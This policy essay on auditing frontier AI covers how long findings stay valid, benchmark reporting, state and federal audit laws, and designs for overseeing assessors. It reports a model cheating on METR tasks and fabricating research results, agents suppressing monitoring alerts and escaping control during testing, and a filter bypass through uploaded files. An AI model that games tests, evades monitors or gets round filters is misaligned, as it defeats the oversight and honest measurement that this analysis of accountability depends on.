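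Suppose an assessor tests Model M 3.1 in March 2027 with standard filters and web search on. It sends 3,000 typed requests, gets no usable help with biological weapons, and concludes that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. On May 10, the developer lets users upload files. The weights and filters are unchanged, but the filters read only typed text, so an attacker can now bypass them by putting a request in a file.

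From that day, the finding no longer covers the public product, even though there has been no misuse yet. The assessor suspends the finding and sends 300 of the requests as uploaded files. Six get usable answers, a 2% rate that is 20 times the claimed limit. The finding about typed requests may still be true, but the developer can no longer say that Model M meets the limit. After extending the filters to files, the developer needs about 3,000 new attempts without a failure to support the original claim again. It also needs a check that the new filters haven't weakened the old ones.

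The assessor in this example knew about the change, but routine tests may also catch a change that the developer doesn't announce. If the failure rate has jumped from almost zero to 2%, an assessor who sends 100 varied requests a day, some of them in files, has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day. If the rate has risen only to 0.2%, the assessor needs about 15 days for a 95% chance. The requests should come from ordinary-looking accounts, so that neither the developer nor the model can treat them differently.

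A finding should remain valid after minor changes, such as a typo fix. Otherwise the assessor would have to start again each time. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on which changes are large enough to matter. For a given assessment, the developer and assessor can agree on a list of changes that would suspend a finding, such as a new tool, a looser filter or a new group of users with weaker safeguards. They should also set a date when the finding expires even if none of these changes has occurred, because no list will include every change that turns out to matter.

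## Reporting results so that people can understand and compare them

A result is legible if a non-expert can tell what the assessor checked, against which criteria, how thoroughly and with what outcome. Two results are comparable if a difference between them reflects the systems rather than the assessment methods. Many published results on frontier AI fall short on one or both counts, even when the people who produced them are open about their methods. Two cases from 2026 show how, both concerning what a model can do. Capability matters for safety because developers' frameworks tie safeguards to it.

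### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people needed, rather than measuring the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a reader who compares a model's score with "humans solve 100%" is comparing two different measures.

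ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize long sessions. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

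OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol was tested with the standard harness and Astra with a different one, which the table mentioned only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had repeated the comparison in its own launch coverage. With the standard harness for both models, the gap is 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement.

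OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its settings. In July it examined why Sol did so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game, neither of which ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

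ARC Prize accepts that both set-ups are useful and now publishes both scores, with labels. A hospital choosing between developers should compare scores from the standard harness. If it has already chosen OpenAI and will use these features, the other score is more useful. OpenAI was wrong to put scores from different set-ups in the same row.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 11 hours.

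In June 2026, METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
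| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester excludes those attempts. The same tasks are therefore longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule, shorter under the second, and exactly at it under the third.

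Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but the model may have been able to honestly solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. Excluding those attempts assumes that the tasks were no harder than the rest, but the model may have cheated because they were harder. For Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

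METR said none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

The estimates of 11.3 hours for Sol and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 don't show which model ranks higher, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out. The test also changes. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January after revising its tasks and software, and most of the numbers moved a little. The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more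 open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon reported without the version of the test is therefore hard to compare with any other.

### A fixed layout

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might get a shortened or redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes regulators get the full one.

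A fixed layout lets readers see when something is missing. In a footnote to its post on Sol, METR explains that OpenAI had the right to approve the text, that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. METR also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but if every report had a line for "who could change this text", readers wouldn't have to look for the answer in a footnote, and they would question an assessor who left the line blank.

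Partial reporting templates exist. STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how each test relates to a real threat and how well people do on it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader framework that covers how a company builds and deploys a system and what the system produces. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers the assessor's access and conflicts of interest.

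These templates mostly help with legibility. Astra's two scores would fit equally well in the same box on a form.

### Shared definitions of dangerous capability

Developers also use similar words for different dangers. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI rated a model "High" for biology if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training both to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to deploy them. It had no 2021 baseline. A model could cross one threshold and not the other, so a buyer can't rank two developers by whether each says its model crossed its threshold.

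A shared definition would have to specify who the user is, what they are trying to do, what other help they have, and how much difference the model has to make. For example, it could be based on how much more often biology graduates complete a specific harmless laboratory task with the model than with a search engine alone. Developers could still disagree about how large an increase is acceptable, but they would report their results on the same scale.

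Standards bodies haven't got this far. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, proposed an outline for an AI testing standard that would guide the choice of methods without prescribing any. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). Its members may know best which tests work, but they also have an interest in thresholds they can meet.

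### Publishing the test conditions

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the government institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that assessors always score answers in the same way across tests. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the tests, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. If assessors adapt the prompts to each model, they should record what they changed and how it affected the result.

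Britain's AI Security Institute hopes that such guidance will make evaluations easier to compare. But this document does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results, and many of the most disputed safety claims concern these topics.

At a minimum, an assessor should report the model version, reasoning effort, harness, tools, number of questions and attempts, grading method, and treatment of cheating. Developers don't always report these details. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, reports that OpenAI also changed five figures after the launch. Astra's rate on that test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations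 vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggests that companies should have to explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

Even the choice of models can change a result. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 said its AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, while METR's November report put the factor at 1.9. METR explained it had included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Without that explanation, a reader might have thought METR was contradicting Anthropic.

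ARC Prize keeps its questions secret but publishes its testing code, the settings for each model and replays of the games. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it explains why. This openness lets outsiders catch discrepancies. For example, ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in its table cost more than $17,000.

### Two assessors, one system

The most direct way to find out whether a result depends on the assessor is to have a second assessor test the same system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes two ways to do this. In replication testing, the second assessor uses the same prompts and scoring, which can reveal coding errors or a grader's bias. In a robustness assessment, the second assessor uses its own methods, which can reveal that the first test measured the wrong thing. The Forum says that because replication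 is expensive, developers more often request it for surprising, safety-critical or borderline results than for whole sets of tests.

In November 2024, experts from American, British and Singaporean government institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

Chance can also make two assessors disagree. Suppose each sends Model M 500 different requests, and one gets 5 harmful answers while the other gets 12. If the assessors were equally likely to get each of the 17 harmful answers, a split at least this uneven would happen about 14% of the time. They need to send more requests before they can attribute the difference to their methods.

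If the gap remains, the two evaluators can each grade the answers the other collected. If one consistently marks more of the same answers as harmful, grading explains at least part of the gap. If their grades match, they can swap requests and run them again to see whether one set is harder. This takes days rather than months, and it would help in cases like GPT-6.2 Astra, where SecureBio and Sequitur Research came to different conclusions about biological capability.

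### A register of finished and unfinished work

Readers comparing two assessors' reports can't account for a third report that was never published. A public register would address this if assessors had to record the claim, model version, criteria and planned end date before starting. Entries would be permanent, so if a developer used three assessors and published only one report, the register would show two entries without results.

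The register should also include abandoned assessments, with the reason each was abandoned. METR's evaluation of Sol produced no usable time horizon, but it was one of the more informative evaluations of the year because it showed how often the model cheated. An assessor may also stop because it ran out of money or the developer withdrew access, and a buyer would interpret those reasons very differently.

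The main objection is that an entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The register could keep such entries sealed until the model is released. ARC Prize has a similar rule. It publishes its results on an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's release, and sponsors can't delay this. Assessors such as METR list their own published work, but readers can't tell what is missing from a list that the assessor compiles afterward.

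### A one-page assurance statement

Here is a statement that an assessor might publish about Model M 3.1, the invented model from earlier sections:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | From March 1 to August 31, 2027, the public version of Model M 3.1 gives usable help with biological weapons in fewer than 1 in 1,000 direct requests. No method that skilled attackers find gets usable answers to more than 2 of our 20 hardest questions. |
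| Criteria | The developer chose both limits. Three outside biologists judged the answers under rules they wrote before the test. |
| Scope | Typed requests, with standard filters and web search on. We did not examine the version for approved researchers, use inside the company or protection of the weights. |
| Level | AAL-1 (limited). We tested for four weeks and took the developer's word that we had the same version as customers. |
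| Finding | Supported. None of 3,000 direct requests got usable help, so we are 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ten attackers worked 40 hours each. Their best method got usable answers to 2 of the 20 questions, the most that the claim allows. |
| Limits | Attackers with more time may do better. The model may have recognized some of our requests as tests. This finding does not mean that the model is safe for every use. |
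| Redactions | The developer removed 14 lines that describe the attackers' best method. It had no right to remove conclusions. It refused to show us records of requests that its filters had blocked. |
| Payer | The developer paid us $450,000 in advance, which was 12% of our income last year. |
| Expiry | August 31, 2027, or the day the developer changes the model, its tools or its filters, if that is sooner. |

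In May, when the developer starts letting users upload files, a customer can see from the last line that the statement no longer applies. The finding also shows how narrowly the model met the second limit.

### One grade or a page of detail

Most people won't read even one page, but they can understand a grade quickly. A grade is also easy to put in a purchasing rule, and it can push companies to compete, as crash-test stars did with carmakers. But somebody has to decide which factors count towards the grade.

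The best-known grades for AI developers are in the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Eight outside experts graded eight companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

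These grades help show which companies publish serious safety plans. But the experts relied mostly on public documents and companies' own answers to a questionnaire, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already follows. Averaging also hides weak spots. On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 and an F is worth 0, a company with five Bs and an F averages 2.5, the same as a company that scores 2.5 in every area. A buyer worried about the area with the F couldn't tell the two companies apart from their averages.

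A grade also gives developers something to optimize for, which can do harm when the test captures only part of what matters, as is often the case. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Developers could similarly tune their filters to block the attacks that count toward a grade and leave their systems open to others. Assessors can make this harder by keeping their questions secret and replacing them often. ARC Prize also compares scores on its public and unpublished games for signs that models have been tuned to the test.

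For now, the best compromise is probably to print a short finding for each claim at the top of the full statement, either "supported", "not supported" or "undetermined". METR's work on Sol would have led to a finding of "undetermined". Because each claim has its own finding, nobody has to decide how much good security makes up for weak biological filters, a value judgment that buyers may want to make differently. An insurer should still read the line below the finding, because Model M would have got the same "supported" if its attackers had found no usable answers.

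## Overseeing the assessors: laws and institutions

The statement about Model M would be worthless if its assessor had made up the 3,000 requests. In finance, the PCAOB might catch an auditor who fabricated evidence. No public body inspects the work of frontier AI assessors, although Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would license the assessors of the largest developers.

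### Six jobs and who does them

| Job | Who does it in the older industries | Who does it for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | The FAA for aircraft, accounting boards for company accounts, committees for heaters, governments and private schemes for food | Mostly the developers, within outlines from state laws and the EU code |
| Accredit assessors | The PCAOB registers audit firms and OSHA recognizes laboratories, but domestic food auditors don't need government approval | Nobody |
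| Inspect their work | The PCAOB, OSHA and the FAA | Nobody, though some assessors disclose their working conditions |
| Discipline bad ones | The PCAOB can bar an auditor, and OSHA can revoke a laboratory's recognition | Nobody, though a developer can stop inviting an assessor it dislikes |
| Investigate incidents | The NTSB for crashes, health agencies for outbreaks | The developer, outsiders it lets in, and sometimes prosecutors |
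| Give results consequences | An aircraft without a certificate can't fly, and shops turn away unmarked heaters | Mainly the developer, which decides whether to act on a finding |

Accredited AI certifiers exist, which makes the gap in accreditation easy to overlook. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but a certifier can meet them all without employing anyone who could defeat a model's filters. OSHA avoids this confusion by recognizing a laboratory only for particular standards. An accreditor of AI assessors could likewise recognize them only for particular kinds of claim, such as those about safeguards or security.

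### The first American audit law

California nearly had an audit law first. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to the summary on LegiPlex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An expert group advising the state then called third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), but the law that followed, SB 53, does not require audits.

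Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The House approved it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The table compares SB 315 with the EU's code of practice and the White House accord. The Illinois details come from Levi and colleagues and from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

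| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| What the assessor judges | Whether the developer substantially complied with the act, and its internal controls | The model's risks | The accord calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee |
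| Qualifications | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety; no financial interest in either direction | Knowledge of the risk, skill in testing models, and good information security | None that anyone can enforce |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may forbid copying and require on-site work | Adequate access, information and time; the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests | No enforceable right |
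| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | A report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where one is needed to assess or reduce risks | No enforceable duty |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | None for leaving the code; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act itself | None |
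| Dates | In force from January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Published in July 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Signed on September 29, 2026 |

The Illinois act requires developers, among other things, to follow their own safety frameworks. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit more narrowly, as a check on compliance with that framework alone. On either reading, a company that follows a weak framework can get a good report, much as Jensen Farms did under weak criteria. The assessment of internal controls is more promising, because the auditor must check whether the people responsible for safety have real authority.

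The independence rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns the developer's shares. It is less clear whether the rule excludes one that helps sell the developer's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic. Payment can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The act doesn't appear to give any agency the job of licensing auditors or repeating their work, so it seems to lack checks like those that made auditors honest in Gujarat.

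Officials in Illinois, like the public, will receive a redacted report. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so an investigator could demand it later. A New York State Senate bill would address redactions more directly by having an outside verifier check every year whether the developer's redactions were lawful.

The penalties are low. A first violation costs at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 assessment to cost. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more than one that complied, though it would risk its reputation and a larger penalty for a later violation.

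Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, since accountants may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build up the expertise. The number of people needed may not be large. If ten developers each need six assessors for four months a year, that is 240 months of work, or 20 full-time people. Finding 20 who own no shares in the developers and don't hope to work for them will probably be harder than finding 20 with the right skills.

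### Promises in Europe, Washington and California

Evaluators under the EU code have a more ambitious task than the Illinois auditors because they examine the model itself. But a signatory doesn't need an evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a similar model whose risks it has already assessed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside testers who act in good faith and follow a disclosure policy. That policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

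Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. It still has to meet the AI Act's legal duties, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

The White House accord has the widest political backing but the least legal force. The Associated Press reported in September that the companies had in effect agreed to police themselves. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, although a public promise about safety that turns out to be false can be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

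AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and would give people a way to report misconduct. Enrollment is much weaker than accreditation because it wouldn't show that an auditor is competent. Another California bill from 2025, SB 813, in its original form would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and damage.

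### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It has two layers of checking.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. This would cover some companies that spend heavily but earn too little for the Illinois law to apply. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a federal license. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the IVO could see unredacted records at any time. It would also judge whether the safeguards are adequate, which the yearly audit would not.

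The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, Model M might bring $20 billion in benefits, while a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and find the safeguards adequate, while one that estimates 3% would calculate a loss of $30 billion and find them inadequate. No existing test can distinguish between these two probabilities, so the finding would depend on the IVO's judgment. The definition also requires weighing benefits to some people against the deaths of others, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

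A new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs. An IVO could lose its license if models it verified lacked adequate safeguards. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to pad their reports with minor ones to protect themselves.

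An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and skipping an audit $1 million a day.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for letting the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants officials to be able to demand fixes before a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI supports the mandatory audits without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require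 independent audits of AI models*.

On November 19, Trahan outlined changes that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would set up an Office of AI Security, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports. The changes would also let more protective state laws stand, whereas the bill's July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The sponsors of the July version aimed it at laws such as the one in Illinois. The full text of the revised version was still unpublished ten days after Trahan's outline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

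Companies have a fair argument for uniform rules, since five slightly different audits of the same model would waste scarce experts' time. But a weak national rule that nobody can improve on would be worse than some duplication. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes a proposed three-year limit on state rules, saying in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

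*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and may prefer a stronger bill to a compromise. Meanwhile, federal review of new models remains voluntary. The president's June executive order requests one month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026).

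### Five designs for oversight

Brundage and colleagues favor a body like the PCAOB, with inspectors who could reopen an assessor's files and rerun its tests. PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards, but few exist for AI. An inspector could confirm that the assessor of Model M sent 3,000 requests, but would find it harder to show that they were the wrong requests.

The FRONTIER Act instead relies on private verifiers that compete under a public goal. Fathom, which developed this model and says it takes no corporate donations, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds that private specialists have more capacity than the Commerce Department.

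Competition may also reward leniency, because the developer picks the verifier. Fathom responds that the government can revoke a bad verifier's license when its work fails in practice. But catastrophes are rare, so identifying a bad verifier this way could take many years. If the models approved by a lenient verifier together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the verifier has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of a clean record after five years. If the yearly risk is 0.1% for a strict verifier, its chance of a clean record is 99.5%. The government would have to find bad work earlier, by repeating verifiers' tests or planting known problems to see whether verifiers find them.

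It would also need enough verifiers that it could do without any one of them. In 2005, American prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters rather than indict it, reportedly in part because Andersen's collapse had left only four big audit firms.

Under a third design, the government does the testing. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department run standardized and sometimes classified evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters goes further and would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release. Government testing avoids fees from developers, but the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing its findings shows how vulnerable it is to political pressure. The draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would give CAISI a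 basis in law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. It would then be harder to abolish CAISI, but just as easy to stop it from publishing.

Supporters of self-regulation can point to the institute that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which inspects and rates their plants. Its ratings matter because they affect what a plant pays for insurance and because a government regulator can close a dangerous plant. The White House accord has neither pressure behind it. Joseph Miller, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that developers probably won't do enough unless the government steps in.

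Insurers could enforce standards too. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, already combines insurance with its own standard and audits. This can work for ordinary losses, such as wrong refunds given by an agent, but it works badly for catastrophes because policies limit how much the insurer pays. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million expects to lose only $50,000 a year, so it has no reason to buy even a $300,000 assessment.

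| Design | Capture by those it oversees | Shortage of experts | Speed of change | Recognition abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB-style body | A compulsory levy protects it from assessors, but not from politicians | Needs a small, very skilled staff | Slow if it has to write detailed standards first | Can make agreements with foreign counterparts, as the PCAOB does |
| Licensed verifiers | High risk if developers choose them | Can pay well, but competitors split a small pool | Can change methods without a new law | Depends on other governments accepting the license |
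| Government testing | No fees, but national companies may have political friends | Has to compete with developers' salaries | New tests can be quick, new powers slow | Easiest among allies that already test together |
| Self-regulation | Highest risk | Can borrow developers' own staff | Fastest | The same rules can apply worldwide |
| Insurers | Low for losses they cover | Have to hire the same assessors as everyone else | Can change terms at each renewal | Hard where liability laws differ |

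A combination of these approaches looks stronger than any one alone. A public body could license private assessors, assign them to developers and repeat some of their tests. This would keep most of the flexibility that Fathom wants without letting developers choose their own assessors.

Even good national systems may not accept one another's results. Illinois can treat compliance with an equivalent federal rule as compliance with its own, but not compliance with a foreign rule. *LawAI Research Notes II* suggests basing one program on the report that developers prepare under the EU code, then adding whatever each American state requires, so that several authorities could use the same file. The authorities would still have to trust the assessor. Testing laboratories have accreditation bodies that examine one another, but frontier AI has no equivalent bodies.

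### What gives a finding force

An aircraft maker acts on the FAA's findings because it can't sell the aircraft otherwise. Neither the Illinois law nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require approval before each release, so an AI developer with a bad report could usually still launch. Requiring approval is the strongest form of pressure, but relying on it would be risky while assessors disagree about which tests work. The government could mistakenly keep a useful model off the market or lend its authority to an unsafe one.

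Buyers can require outside assessments without waiting for a new law. American agencies have long required many cloud services to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm before agencies use them. A hospital group or state government could similarly refuse to buy a model without a current finding on the claims it cares about. This protects only the buyers who require a finding, and a developer may keep selling to the rest.

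A safe harbor instead rewards developers that pass an assessment with some protection from lawsuits or penalties. This could attract companies that would otherwise refuse to be assessed, but it makes lenient assessors more dangerous. In the earlier example of 100 developers, a lenient assessor passed 16 that didn't comply. Under a full safe harbor, people harmed by those 16 might lose their right to compensation. A narrower version would protect the developer only for the claim that the assessor checked, and only until the finding expired or the developer learned of a problem.

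Assessors also need an incentive to avoid mistakes. The PIP patients had trouble recovering money from TÜV Rheinland partly because its legal duties were limited. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit material misrepresentations in an IVO's reports. Unlimited liability would go too far, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any assessor and few would take the work.

### California's suit against OpenAI

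On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and the company's public statements about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on the case.

California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a community, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also argues that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about the safety of the company's development and testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint contrasts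 OpenAI's promises about safety with models that cheat, deceive monitors and attack other companies. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

The second claim matters most for assurance, because it treats a safety statement like any other statement to customers. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. SB 53, by contrast, excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Vague promises are hard to challenge under either law, because courts often dismiss general boasts that no reasonable person would rely on. A company that says only that it "takes safety seriously" may therefore be better protected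 than one that publishes a failure rate, so legislators who want checkable claims should require them.

The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. One defendant would owe at most $50,000 for twenty misleading statements, but could owe $2.5 billion if the court instead counted a million misled customers.

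The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow suits like this, because it preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally.

Much of the state's evidence seems to have come from OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A company shouldn't escape responsibility by disclosing its failures, but other developers may conclude that it is safer to record and publish less.

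### An investigator for AI incidents

Aviation handles this conflict by separating the search for causes from punishment. The NTSB can't impose fines, and American law bars parties from using its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Parties can use much of the underlying evidence, though, so victims can still make their case.

An AI investigator could work the same way. It would need the power to preserve and demand logs, question staff and examine models. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach had none of these powers. The investigator should also be independent of any agency that licenses assessors, because it might have to criticize a finding that the agency had relied on.

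Such a body would depend on companies' records to do its job. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late unless companies record events as they happen. An agent that disables its monitor may also destroy the best evidence of what it did, so developers would have to store logs where their agents can't alter them.

The investigator would also have to hear about incidents. Illinois counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face breach.

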